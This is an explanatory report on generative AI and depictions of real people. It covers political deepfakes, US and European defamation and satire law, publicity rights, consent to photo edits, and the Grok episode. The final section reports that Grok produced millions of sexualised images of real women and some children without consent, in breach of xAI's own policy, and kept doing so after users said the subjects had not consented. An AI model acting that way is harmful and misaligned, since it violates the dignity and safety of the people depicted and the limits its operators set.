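# How generative models should treat depictions of sitting officials and private people

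## The people, the kinds of depiction and what is at stake

Generative models are AI systems that produce images, video, speech or text on request. Users often ask for depictions of real people, such as the president as a film villain, a speech in a senator's voice or a limerick about a neighbour. A depiction is any output that shows, imitates or describes an identifiable real person. The companies that run these models decide which depictions the models will produce, and courts and legislatures limit what users may do with them. Most of the rules depend on who the person is and whether an audience could mistake the depiction for a record of a real event.

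Output that could fool an audience is now easy to obtain. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Netanyahu with His Arms Around Hakeem Jeffries* (2026) examines a November 2026 picture, made with an OpenAI tool, of the Israeli prime minister embracing the Democratic leaders of the US House and Senate. Such forgeries are commonly called deepfakes. The US Government Accountability Office, in a definition that The Washington Times (2026) repeats, limits the term to highly realistic forgeries of real people, though many writers also apply it to obvious cartoons.

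### Officials, candidates and everyone else

A sitting official currently holds public office, by election or appointment. A candidate is running for office and may already hold one. Both are public figures, a larger group that includes anyone widely known or prominent in public affairs, such as a film star. A limited-purpose public figure is public only in connection with one controversy, like a resident who leads the campaign against a new runway. Everyone else is a private person.

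In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the US Supreme Court kept it harder for officials and public figures to win a libel case than for private people, and gave two reasons. Well-known people can usually reach an audience to contradict a lie, and most of them chose their exposure. The Court gave more weight to the second reason, writing that anyone who seeks office runs the risk of "closer public scrutiny". The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly in *Lingens v. Austria* (1986). According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, criticism of a politician may go further than criticism of a private individual because the politician has knowingly invited it.

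The categories of official and private person overlap, and a town councillor can be a public official in an American court but a private individual on Instagram. The Supreme Court had no doubt in 1964 that an elected city commissioner was a public official, though, as Usman (2015) recounts in *Defamation and the Government Employee*, it left open how far down the ranks of government the label reaches. According to Facebook's *Definition of Public Figures* (2020), the company then counted anyone who reached a government position through a political process as a public figure, and its staff proposed to count only those at state, national or supranational level. Meta's present rules on abusive posts, *Bullying and Harassment*, count as public figures state and national officials, candidates for those offices, people with more than a million followers and people with substantial news coverage.

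A former president stops being a sitting official on the day the successor takes over, but remains a public figure, probably for life, and may run again. Joe Biden was the challenger in August 2020, when an edited clip appeared to show him snoring through an interview. Six months later he was president, and a doctored photograph showed him asleep in the Oval Office, as O'Rourke (2021) records in *Video clips disprove claim about Biden's meeting with Israeli prime minister*. Candidates can lose public-figure status sooner. Under its 2020 definition, Facebook treated a losing candidate as a public figure for up to 30 days after the election. One person can also belong to two groups at once. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky congressman, was both an official and a candidate when an AI-generated attack ad ran against him in 2026. His defeat ended his candidacy, but a defeated incumbent normally stays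 in office until the term ends.

Bystanders who go viral are hard to classify as public or private. The Supreme Court thought in 1974 that truly involuntary public figures "must be exceedingly rare", but that was before most people carried a camera. *The Dark Side of "Going Viral"*, an article on the Kentucky Law Journal's site, compares a high-school student who becomes a TikTok star by accident with Nicholas Sandmann, a teenager caught up in protests in Washington. According to the article, a test based on public interest would help the accidental star but probably not Sandmann, because of the politics surrounding his case. Meta's "limited scope" public figures include activists, journalists and people who became famous involuntarily, and Meta gives them more protection than other public figures. This category differs from the similarly named limited-purpose public figure in US law, who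 has usually chosen to enter a controversy. A bystander who starts campaigning has made that choice. In *Jerusalem v Austria* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights held that private individuals who voluntarily enter public debate must also tolerate more criticism.

Even schoolteachers are hard to classify. Connecticut's supreme court overturned a $10,000 award to a junior-high-school teacher because it held that teachers are public officials. Gursky (1994), in *Teachers Are 'Public Officials,' Conn. Court Rules*, counted four states whose courts had taken that view and four whose courts had rejected it. Illinois was among those that had taken it, but Student Press Law Center's *Illinois elementary teacher not a public figure* (1998) reports a later Illinois ruling the other way. In ordinary speech, a teacher is a private person, since teaching is a job and not an office.

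### From photorealistic video to the factual profile

A photorealistic image or video looks like a record of something that happened. AAP FactCheck's *Middle finger salute images are AI fakes* examined photorealistic images of an Australian senator, Fatima Payman, making rude gestures in parliament, one of which was published by a Facebook page run from Vietnam. A cartoon is visibly drawn or exaggerated. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes videos that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted of a "cartoonishly oafish" Vice President JD Vance.

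An edit of an uploaded photograph changes only part of it. The room and lighting are still real, which makes the result harder to spot. A model given just a name can draw only the faces it has learned, and it can fail even with some well-known people. When researchers at Columbia asked the image tools of Meta and xAI for pictures of Zohran Mamdani, then running for mayor of New York, both produced a poor likeness. Making a recognizable likeness of a private person therefore usually requires an uploaded photograph.

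*Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers* (Harper, 2024) describes tools that can clone a person's voice from as little as 15 seconds of recorded speech. In the best-known political case, a robocall used a clone of Biden's voice to discourage New Hampshire residents from voting in the Democratic primary.

Text depictions are mainly of three kinds. The first is mockery, such as a satirical poem or sketch. The second is the invented quotation, which readers may mistake for a real one. The third is the factual profile, which is meant to be true, so an error in it does a different kind of damage than a joke does.

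Real cases mix these forms. Ken Paxton's campaign for a Texas Senate seat released an ad in which a realistic AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, delivered remarks that Talarico had made, but the campaign had altered some of the wording and dropped some of the context, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). The ad combined photorealistic video, an imitated voice and a partly invented quotation.

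This list omits satire because satire is a purpose that any of these forms can serve. Satire uses exaggeration or ridicule to comment on a person or on public affairs. A maker's claim that a depiction is satire is weak evidence that it is. After the White House posted an altered image in January 2026 and called it a meme, Cornell's David Rand said in Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026) that the label looked like an attempt to pass the image off as a joke.

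In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) sorted 70 items from the 2024 US presidential election by whether they looked real and whether they flattered their subject.

| | Flattering | Unflattering |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Unrealistic | 43.5% | 34.8% |

Realistic attacks, which most people picture when they hear "deepfake", accounted for about eight items. The sample is small, and it comes from a year when Google and OpenAI did not allow AI images of public figures. Both have since loosened their rules, so the realistic share may well be higher now. Still, a rule that treats every political fake as an attempted fraud would have been wrong about most of what people made in 2024.

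### Dignity, deception and criticism

The person depicted has an interest in dignity and privacy. Cavedon-Taylor (2025) argues in *Deepfakes and Democracy* that the best-documented harm is to this interest, and that it falls mainly on women. One of his examples is "Jodie", a British woman who found deepfakes of herself online and learned that a close male friend from university had made them. A fake can hurt the person depicted even if nobody believes it. Few viewers can have thought that the pornographic images of Taylor Swift showed real events, but the images still tied her to those acts in people's minds. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor similarly told Axios that a voter who knows a campaign ad is synthetic may still come away disliking the politician in it.

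The audience has an interest in not being deceived. When a fake video showed the British MP George Freeman defecting to another party, friends and colleagues bombarded him with messages accusing him of betrayal, according to The Observer's *Deepfakes are undermining faith in politics* (2026). Harper worries that a fake showing a candidate conceding or being killed could keep voters at home if it spreads on or near election day.

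Cavedon-Taylor finds no evidence that fakes have swung an election, and cites an analysis of attempts in ten countries during 2023 that found little effect. That should temper the more dramatic warnings, though it is weak evidence about the better and more permissive tools that came later. Fakes can also do harm indirectly. Nate Persily of Stanford thinks the main danger is that politicians will dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* discusses this advantage, known as the "liar's dividend".

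Finally, everyone has an interest in criticising the powerful, and officials have long used the law to prevent it. The city commissioner in the 1964 case sued *The New York Times* over small errors in an advertisement that supported the civil rights movement. Usman recounts that in the eighteen months after a local jury sided with the commissioner, southern officials filed libel suits for more than $300 million, and the newspaper pulled its reporters out of Alabama. Ridicule is an old form of such criticism, and it works by showing things that did not happen.

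These interests mostly align for a private person, who has dignity to protect and seldom any power to criticise. They conflict when the person is an official. The public needs room to mock people in power, so an official has to put up with more mockery than a private person would. But that power also makes a convincing fake more dangerous, since more people will see it and some of them will vote or spend money because of it.

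A cartoon reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. After an attack on the congresswoman Ilhan Omar, fake pictures circulated showing her posing with her attacker, who held a fistful of bribe money. They were cartoonish and hard to believe, but Mother Jones' *AI Fakes Spread Disinformation. Is the Distrust They Create Even Worse?* (2026) found that people used them as "proof" that she had staged the attack.

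### Nine requests

A small set of requests illustrates the conflict. Each is for a depiction of the same mildly embarrassing scene, a person asleep at a public meeting, and only the person and the form vary. The challenger in these requests is running to become head of government and holds no office.

| | Photorealistic image | Cartoon | Mocking poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | The prime minister asleep at a public meeting, as if in a press photograph | The same scene as a newspaper cartoon | A poem about the prime minister dozing through the meeting |
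| Challenger | The challenger asleep, as if in a press photograph | The same scene as a newspaper cartoon | A poem about the challenger dozing through the meeting |
| Schoolteacher | A named local teacher asleep, as if in a press photograph | The same scene as a newspaper cartoon | A poem about the teacher dozing through the meeting |

The scene could easily have happened, and it is neither sexual nor criminal. If it shows a politician, it also amounts to a comment on their fitness for the job.

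What the top left request describes has already happened several times. In April 2026, a self-described meme account posted a clip edited to show President Trump nodding off at a White House event and knocking himself out on his desk. Malashenko found in *EDITED Video Of Trump Falling Asleep On Resolute Desk Is NOT Real* (2026) that the full recording showed only his eyes closed for up to ten seconds at a time. The clip exaggerated something real, as satire does. Other users then cropped out the watermark that pointed to the meme account, and the clip spread as news.

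In July a satirist posted a video on YouTube of Trump slumped asleep at a dinner, with snoring noises and a "Made with AI" notice. *FAKE Video, Screenshot Show Trump Asleep At White House Correspondents' Dinner* (Thompson, 2026) reports that stills from the video spread without either and looked more believable than the video. A detection tool did not classify the clip as AI-generated but put the chance of a face-swap at 65.1%. A company that receives the original request for such a video does not see what happens to the result later.

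A president has one advantage over the other two people in the grid because cameras follow him everywhere. Malashenko could check the desk clip against a full recording, and Payne (2026), in *NO EVIDENCE Photo Of Donald Trump Sleeping With His Mouth Open*, could point out that no professional photograph of the Fourth of July fireworks showed him sleeping that way. A challenger gets less coverage, at least early in a campaign, and any correction must reach voters by a fixed date.

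The teacher has no press corps and probably no recording of the meeting. Far fewer people would see the fake, but they might include the head of the school and the pupils' parents. The poem is also hard to judge here, because it cannot pass for a photograph but still contains the claim that a named person fell asleep at work. A model can write it without a picture of the teacher.

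## How the law treats satire and false statements about officials and private people

A poem that says a named teacher slept through a meeting could lead to a defamation suit if the teacher was awake. Defamation is a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. In the United States, officials have to prove more than private people do to win a defamation suit.

### Officials, public figures and private people in American courts

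The rule for officials comes from *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1964. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police in Montgomery, Alabama, sued *The New York Times* over a civil rights advertisement that supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. had placed in March 1960. The advertisement got several details wrong. Protesting students in Montgomery had sung the national anthem, not "My Country, 'Tis of Thee", nobody had padlocked their dining hall, and the police had arrested King four times, not seven. The advertisement did not name Sullivan, only about 35 copies of that day's paper had gone to Montgomery County, and he did not try to show that he had lost money. The trial judge told the jury to presume falsity and malice, and it awarded him the full $500,000 he had asked for.

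The Supreme Court threw out the award. It held that an official cannot recover damages for a false statement about official conduct without proving "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Actual malice does not require spite. The Court worried that critics who had to guarantee every detail would censor themselves, keeping quiet even about things that are true for fear of failing to prove them in court. Sullivan's award was a thousand times the largest fine under Alabama's criminal libel law. In 1971 the Court applied the same rule to candidates.

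Three years after *Sullivan*, the Supreme Court considered people who had influence but no office in *Curtis Publishing Co. v. Butts* (1967), which combined two cases. In the first, *The Saturday Evening Post* had accused Wally Butts, the athletic director at the University of Georgia, of fixing a football game by giving his team's plays to the opposing coach. Its source was an insurance salesman on criminal probation who had overheard a phone call through an electronic fault, and the magazine published the story without looking at his notes or watching the film of the game. In the second, the Associated Press had reported that Edwin Walker, a former general, led a charge against federal marshals during a riot over the admission of a Black student to the University of Mississippi. Its reporter was at the scene and filed the story almost immediately.

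Butts kept an award of $460,000 and Walker lost his, but the justices disagreed about why. Justice Harlan and three colleagues wanted a test easier than actual malice for public figures, who would win if a publisher had departed drastically from the standards of responsible journalism. The other five favoured actual malice, as the Supreme Court later noted in *Gertz*, and that became the rule, so a film star has to prove actual malice just as a senator does.

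Elmer Gertz, the plaintiff in that later case, was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a youth whom a policeman had killed. A magazine of the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, called him a "Leninist", implied that he had a criminal record and accused him of helping to plan a plot against the police. The magazine's editor checked none of this. The trial judge thought that actual malice should apply because the article dealt with a public issue. The Supreme Court disagreed and made the standard depend on who the plaintiff was instead of on the topic. Gertz had written books and served in civic groups, but none of the prospective jurors had heard of him, so he counted as a private person.

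States may set their own standard for private people as long as they require some fault, and most have chosen negligence, a lack of reasonable care. Private plaintiffs therefore have less to prove than officials, but unless they prove actual malice, they can recover damages only for actual injury, which includes humiliation and mental anguish as well as lost income. Connecticut treats teachers as public officials, so a teacher there would have to prove actual malice, while a teacher in another state might only have to prove negligence.

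Limited-purpose public figures are in between, and have to prove actual malice only for statements connected with a particular controversy. Publicity alone does not put someone in this group. In *Time, Inc. v. Firestone* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a wealthy couple's much-reported divorce was not the relevant kind of public controversy, and that the wife had not chosen to publicise her marriage by going to court. Someone whose embarrassing moment goes viral could probably make a similar argument.

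Unlike these publishers, the pornographic magazine *Hustler* did not present its story as true. In 1983 it printed a fake Campari advertisement in which Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister, recalled a drunken "first time" with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom described it as a parody. The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because no one could reasonably take the advertisement as describing real events, but it awarded him $200,000 for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

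In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court overturned that award. It held that public figures and officials cannot recover for emotional distress over such a caricature unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. Falwell had argued that material this outrageous deserved no protection. Chief Justice Rehnquist conceded that the advertisement was at best distantly related to political cartoons, but he doubted that any principled standard could separate the two. He reasoned that jurors deciding what was "outrageous" would rely on their own tastes. He also noted that cartoonists had always been unfair, citing an early cartoon that showed George Washington as an ass.

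### What the maker of a fake knows

The actual malice rule gives little protection to someone who fabricates a picture. A reporter who gets a story wrong usually believed it, but anyone who asks a model for the prime minister asleep at a public meeting knows that the scene is invented. If knowing that were enough for liability, every satirist would be liable. *Hustler* won against Falwell in 1988 because nobody could have believed the advertisement. Justice White, who saw the difficulty of applying actual malice to satire, agreed that Falwell should lose but wrote that the 1964 decision had "little to do with this case", because the jury had found no assertion of fact.

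The Supreme Court of Texas considered this problem in *New Times, Inc. v. Isaacks* (2004). A juvenile judge had ordered a 13-year-old boy detained over a Halloween story he wrote for school about shooting a teacher. The *Dallas Observer*, an alternative weekly, responded with a fictional news report in which the same judge jailed a six-year-old girl for her book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. In the article, the authorities shackled the girl's ankles after learning that she had once sprayed a boy with pineapple juice, and a religious group had the acronym GOOF. The *Observer* ran the article in its "News" section without labeling it as satire and attributed made-up quotations to the real judge and district attorney. Some readers believed it. Both officials sued, arguing that satirists always act with actual malice because they know their words are false.

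The Texas court rejected the argument because *Hustler* would have lost under the same reasoning. A court must first decide whether a reasonable reader could take the piece as stating actual facts. If not, the claim fails. If so, an official must still prove that the publisher knew a reasonable reader could take it that way, or recklessly disregarded that possibility. Knowing that the scene is false is not enough, since a satirist always knows that.

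This reasonable reader is fairly sophisticated, reads the whole article, considers what kind of publication it is in and can recognise irony. Evidence that real people were fooled does not settle the matter, and neither does the presence or absence of a disclaimer. The *Observer*'s editor later agreed that even intelligent, well-read people could have been misled, but the court considered only what she thought when the article was published. The US Supreme Court declined to review the case, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

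Photorealism makes the reasonable-reader defence much harder to use. The *Observer*'s readers had a whole article in which to notice the shackles and the pineapple juice. Viewers take in a still picture at a glance, and any hint that it is a joke has to come from an absurd scene, the caption or the account that posted it. A photorealistic picture of a president riding a dinosaur is probably as safe as a cartoon. One of a prime minister asleep at a meeting is riskier, because a viewer could reasonably believe it. Its maker knows that the scene is false and may well know that people will believe it. The prime minister would still have to show harm to reputation, and a nap may be too trivial for that, although a fake picture of the prime minister taking a bribe would be serious enough.

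The poem is in a better position because readers expect exaggeration in comic verse. The Supreme Court held in 1970 that a newspaper had not accused a developer of a crime by reporting that people at a council meeting called his negotiating position "blackmail". But if a poem includes a believable claim among the absurd ones, a court would have to decide how a reasonable reader would understand that line in context.

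A publisher does not lose a case just because its altered image looks real, as *Hoffman v. Capital Cities/ABC, Inc.* (2001) shows. *Los Angeles Magazine* had used computers to dress famous film characters in the fashions of spring 1997. It altered a still from *Tootsie* by putting Dustin Hoffman's head on a male model's body in a silk gown. The trial judge awarded Hoffman $3 million in damages and found actual malice, because the magazine knew he had never worn the dress. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed. Hoffman had to prove that the magazine intended readers to think they were seeing his body, and nearly everything around the picture suggested otherwise. The table of contents advertised "digital magic", small copies of the original stills were on the facing page, and most of the other actors in the feature were dead.

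A genuine photograph can cause more legal trouble than an altered one. *Playgirl* put a bare-chested picture of the *Baywatch* actor Jose Solano Jr. on its cover, beside headlines advertising centrefolds and "sexy young stars exposed". Solano sued, saying that readers would expect to find nude pictures of him inside. The Reporters Committee reports that the magazine failed to stop the case from going to a jury.

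Context mattered in both cases, and pictures posted online easily lose it. Stills from the snoring video of President Trump, for example, spread without the video's AI notice. The satirist could cite that notice as evidence of having no intent to deceive. People who merely repost a still mostly cannot be sued successfully, because section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law of 1996, generally shields internet users from liability for material that someone else created. A fake could thus harm an official and leave them with nobody to sue successfully. Compulsory labels would not easily solve this. California tried to require them on AI satire about elections, but a federal judge struck the law down in August 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025) reports.

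Courts still generally protect ordinary comedy. In April 2026 a federal judge in Florida dismissed the influencer Laura Loomer's suit against HBO and the comedian Bill Maher, who had speculated on his show about a sexual relationship between her and Trump. According to Bloomberg Law's *Loomer's Trump Defamation Suit Against HBO, Maher Dismissed* (2026), the judge held that the comments were jokes and not statements of fact. But viewers could see that a comedian was talking, and a synthetic video of Loomer and Trump together would have been a much harder case.

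### Balancing in Europe

In Europe, which has no general actual-malice rule, the European Court of Human Rights weighs free expression against private life case by case, since the European Convention on Human Rights protects both. In *Lingens v. Austria*, the journalist Peter Michael Lingens had accused the Austrian chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, of "the basest opportunism" after Kreisky defended a party leader who had been in the SS. Austrian courts fined Lingens because he could not prove that the accusation was true. The European court found that the fine violated his freedom of expression because, although a journalist may have to prove facts, a value judgement cannot be proved.

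The court gives satire extra protection. *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007) concerned a large painting by Otto Mühl that showed 34 public figures, including Mother Teresa, in sexual positions. Mühl had painted the bodies and used enlarged newspaper photographs for the faces. One of the figures, the politician Walter Meischberger, won damages and a ban on further exhibition in Austria. The Strasbourg court sided with the artists' association that had exhibited the painting, but by only four votes to three. The majority considered the painting a caricature that obviously did not aim to reflect reality. A face-swap that looked real could not rely on that argument, and newer laws on sexual images could also apply to it.

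*Eon v. France* (2013) was less close. Hervé Eon had waved a placard reading "Casse-toi, pov' con" (roughly "Get lost, jerk") at President Nicolas Sarkozy's motorcade. Sarkozy had earlier said the same words to a man who refused to shake his hand at a farm show. A French court convicted Eon of insulting the president and gave him a suspended fine of €30. The European Court of Human Rights found even this penalty disproportionate, because such penalties could discourage satire on matters of public interest. France abolished the offence a few months later.

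The court set out criteria for photographs of private life in *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)* (2012), a case about pictures of Princess Caroline of Monaco on a skiing holiday. Judges consider whether a picture contributes to a debate of general interest, how well known the person is, what the report is about and how the person has behaved towards the media. They also consider the content, form and consequences of publication, and the circumstances in which the picture was taken. The princess lost because the article discussed how the family was coping with the illness of her father, the reigning prince. She had won a case in 2004 over photographs of her daily life that did not contribute to a debate of general interest.

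These criteria would favour a picture of a sleeping prime minister over one of a sleeping teacher, because only the first has much to do with public affairs. They are harder to apply to generated images, because nobody photographed the scene and so there are no circumstances to examine. A court might ask instead where the maker got the face and whether viewers could tell that the picture was synthetic.

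### Germany and the dignity of politicians

A cartoon can be unlawful in Germany even if nobody takes it as fact. In 1987 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the conviction of a cartoonist who had repeatedly drawn Franz Josef Strauss, the premier of Bavaria, as a pig copulating with pigs in judges' robes. German courts examine the message of a satire separately from its exaggerated form, and they are more tolerant of the form. The cartoonist was free to suggest that Strauss had an improperly close relationship with the judiciary, but the court held that the form of the drawings attacked his dignity as a human being, which artistic freedom cannot outweigh.

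*Hustler* reached the opposite result less than a year later, although its advertisement was at least as degrading. The lack of any believable claim settled the matter for the American justices, but it was nearly irrelevant to the German judges because an obvious fiction can still humiliate a person. A company that answers a request with a cartoon instead of a photorealistic image therefore removes most of the legal risk in the United States, but not necessarily in Germany.

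The Böhmermann affair tested the same limits with a text. In March 2016 the comedian Jan Böhmermann read a poem on German television that accused Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, of bestiality and other sexual acts. He introduced it as an example of what German law does not allow. Turkey asked for a prosecution under section 103 of the criminal code, which punished insults to foreign heads of state, and Angela Merkel's government gave the necessary permission. Prosecutors dropped the case that October for insufficient evidence of a crime, and the repeal of section 103 took effect in 2018. Erdoğan also sued in the civil courts, where a Hamburg court banned 18 of the poem's 24 lines and Böhmermann's appeals failed. The court banned those lines despite his introduction, which suggests that a disclaimer helps little when the complaint is about degradation.

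German law is also stricter about ambiguity. In *VI ZR 426/24* (2025), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, confirmed that judges should in principle prohibit an ambiguous statement if any reading that is not far-fetched violates someone's personality rights. For claims for money, however, judges use the reading more favourable to the speaker. The Texas court, by contrast, looked for the overall meaning that a reasonable reader would find. If German judges apply the rule on prohibitions to generated pictures, they could ban a photorealistic image that many people recognise as a joke, because others might reasonably take it as real.

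### Laws that protect officials more than others

Section 188 of the German criminal code gives politicians more protection than private people have. A public insult normally carries a maximum of two years in prison, but section 188 raises this to three if the insult is connected with the victim's position in public life and could make their public work substantially harder. It also raises the penalties for defamation. Parliament extended the section to simple insults in 2021, in a package of laws against right-wing extremism and hate crime, and made clear that it covers local politicians.

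The law is easiest to justify for those local politicians. A town councillor may have no press office or bodyguards, and may give up the post after enough abuse, which also hurts voters. But the law also covers federal ministers, who have plenty of ways to respond. In November 2024, police searched the home of a Bavarian pensioner who had shared a picture of the economy minister, Robert Habeck, with a shampoo brand's logo altered to call him a "Schwachkopf", or moron. Prosecutors did not pursue the insult allegation. Even so, a search is a heavy response to a mild joke, and people who hear about it may decide not to share similar jokes.

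Several countries give heads of state special protection against insult. Thailand punishes insults to the king, queen, heir or regent with three to fifteen years in prison for each offence. Turkey's penalty for insulting the president is one to four years in prison. A Turkish court gave Vedat Şorli a suspended sentence of more than eleven months for Facebook posts that included a caricature of Barack Obama kissing Erdoğan, who was wearing a dress. The Strasbourg court ruled in Şorli's favour in 2021 and found that a head of state's position could not justify such special protection. Germany still has a separate offence of disparaging its own federal president. A company that offers one image model worldwide therefore has some users who could go to prison for mocking their leaders with pictures that would be legal elsewhere.

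### Selling someone's face or voice

The right of publicity protects the commercial value of a person's identity, so a depiction can violate it without being false or insulting. State law governs it in the US, and California's version is among the most influential. Advertisers are the usual defendants. Long before software could imitate voices, Bette Midler and Tom Waits sued successfully over commercials in which singers imitated theirs.

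The California Supreme Court had to reconcile this right with free speech in *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup, Inc.* (2001). Saderup, an artist, had sold lithographs and T-shirts with his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy trio, and the company that owned the rights to their likenesses sued. The court devised the transformative-use test, which protects an artist whose work adds enough creative expression to become more than a likeness. The Ninth Circuit summarised the decision as allowing no free-speech defence for "a literal depiction or imitation of a celebrity for commercial gain". Saderup lost because his drawing, though skilful, was a faithful likeness.

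This test, like the reasonable-reader test, favours stylised depictions over realistic ones. In 2003 the same California court protected a comic book that depicted the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter as half-human worms. Ten years later the Ninth Circuit refused to protect a video game that realistically recreated the college quarterback Sam Keller playing football. A T-shirt with a photorealistic image of a senator giving a speech would be closer to the video game than to the comic book.

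Most political satire never reaches that stage, because it does not sell anything. Hoffman's right-of-publicity claim failed because the fashion feature was more than an advertisement, even though the magazine hoped that celebrities would raise its profile. California's statute also exempts uses connected with news, public affairs or political campaigns. Officials therefore have weak claims under this branch of the law too, unless someone uses their face to sell a product.

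Rulings on AI satire outside elections still seem to be rare, but in August 2025 a Berlin court decided a case brought by Manfred Lehmann, the voice actor who dubs Bruce Willis into German. A YouTuber with 190,000 subscribers and an online shop had used an AI imitation of Lehmann's voice in two videos. IPKat's *Berlin Regional Court indirectly exclaims 'Yippee-ki-yay' to AI-voice cloning* (2025) reports that the YouTuber claimed to have bought the voice and the right to use it for satire. According to Hogan Lovells' *Voice Actor v. YouTube Creator*, the videos criticised the German government, and several commenters recognised the actor.

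PPC Land's *German court rules AI voice cloning violates personality rights* reports that the court treated the clone as it would a human impersonator and ordered the YouTuber to pay €4,000. Neither satire nor artistic freedom justified the use. The satire defence was weak because the target was the government, which Lehmann had nothing to do with. The defence would have been stronger if the YouTuber had cloned the chancellor's voice to mock the chancellor, at least if listeners could tell that the chancellor was not really speaking.

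## Private people: consent, uploaded photographs and sexual images

A model cannot draw the sleeping schoolteacher from a name alone, so a user who wants a convincing fake uploads a photograph, perhaps from the school's website, and asks the model to close the teacher's eyes and change the background to a meeting room.

On the social network X, users could reply to anyone's post and ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter the picture in it. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the eight days up to 1 January 2026. Nearly all were replies, and 97.5% of those came from someone other than the author of the original post. That figure includes ordinary questions as well as requests for images. In a separate sample of 20,000 images made by Grok, Google's Gemini model recognised a public figure in only 6%. Gemini probably missed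 some minor celebrities, but most of the other images presumably showed ordinary users.

### Consent to an edit

A company can block requests that name a president. It cannot do the same for private people unless it collects a photograph of everyone who might object and compares each upload with the collection, which would be a serious invasion of privacy. An opt-out is no better, because private people are unlikely to know that anyone is making pictures of them. A rule that protects them therefore has to depend on what the user wants to do to the photograph and whether the person in it has agreed.

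OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) forbids users to edit pictures of any real person without that person's explicit consent. When the request is only text, however, the tool can often draw public figures by name unless they have opted out through a form. Taken literally, these rules let a user ask for an image of the prime minister asleep at a meeting but not upload a press photograph of the prime minister and close the eyes, even if the two results look the same. The distinction makes little sense for a prime minister, but it matters a great deal for a private person such as a teacher, whose likeness the tool can usually produce only from an uploaded photograph.

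Taken literally, the rule also covers edits that nobody would want to forbid, such as brightening a wedding photograph or removing strangers from a beach picture without asking everyone in it. Google's policy on prohibited uses, as revised in December 2024, is narrower and bans intimate images made without consent and impersonation meant to deceive. A company cannot check consent and has only the user's word for it. It can reasonably accept that word for a change of background, but not for the removal of clothes.

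Officials and private people should have the same minimum protection against sexual images. Nobody should make a realistic sexual image of a person without that person's consent, and nobody should make one of a child at all, because a child cannot consent. Officials have accepted scrutiny of how they do their jobs, but a fake nude contributes nothing to that scrutiny. Sexual satire of the powerful has a long history, including the *Hustler* advertisement and Otto Mühl's painting, but neither looked like a record of a real event. A satirist can still draw a cartoon of a minister in bed with a lobbyist, so the minimum restricts political criticism very little.

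### The Grok episode

xAI's acceptable use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people before the flood of such images began. In late December 2025, X users started asking Grok to undress people in photographs, mostly women. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and the number of requests exploded. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported for *The New York Times* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

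There are two estimates of how many of the images were sexual. The *Times* ran two AI models over 525,000 of them, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. It concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, used a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that 65%, or about three million, were sexualised. The Center also counted men and children, and its definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear, so a picture like Musk's joke about himself would qualify. Its sample contained 101 sexualised images of children. Scaling that up to the total of 4.6 million images given in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* yields about 23,000.

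Neither estimate measured consent, and some users may have wanted pictures of themselves. Even so, the lower figure is very large. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Bouchaud also found cases in which teenagers asked Grok for harmless pictures of themselves, for instance as a ballerina, men replied with sexual requests about the same photographs, and Grok complied.

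X at first put the responsibility on its users. A spokesperson quoted by TechSpot warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. On 8 January X restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. X tightened the restrictions about a week later. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok's account would no longer alter pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. Grok would also not generate such pictures from scratch in places where they were illegal.

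The new limits had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's separate app and website continued to make sexual images in private. X had removed the public spectacle, the part most likely to bring in regulators, but had done nothing to protect a woman whose colleague used the app.

Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January and kept it open after X announced its changes. France, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil were also investigating, and the European Commission opened a case later that month. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Ofcom had only reached the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law by mid-October. It also cites findings reported by Reuters that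 Grok still made sexualised images even when users said outright that the subjects had not consented. On those findings, Grok's filter was not applying a consent rule.

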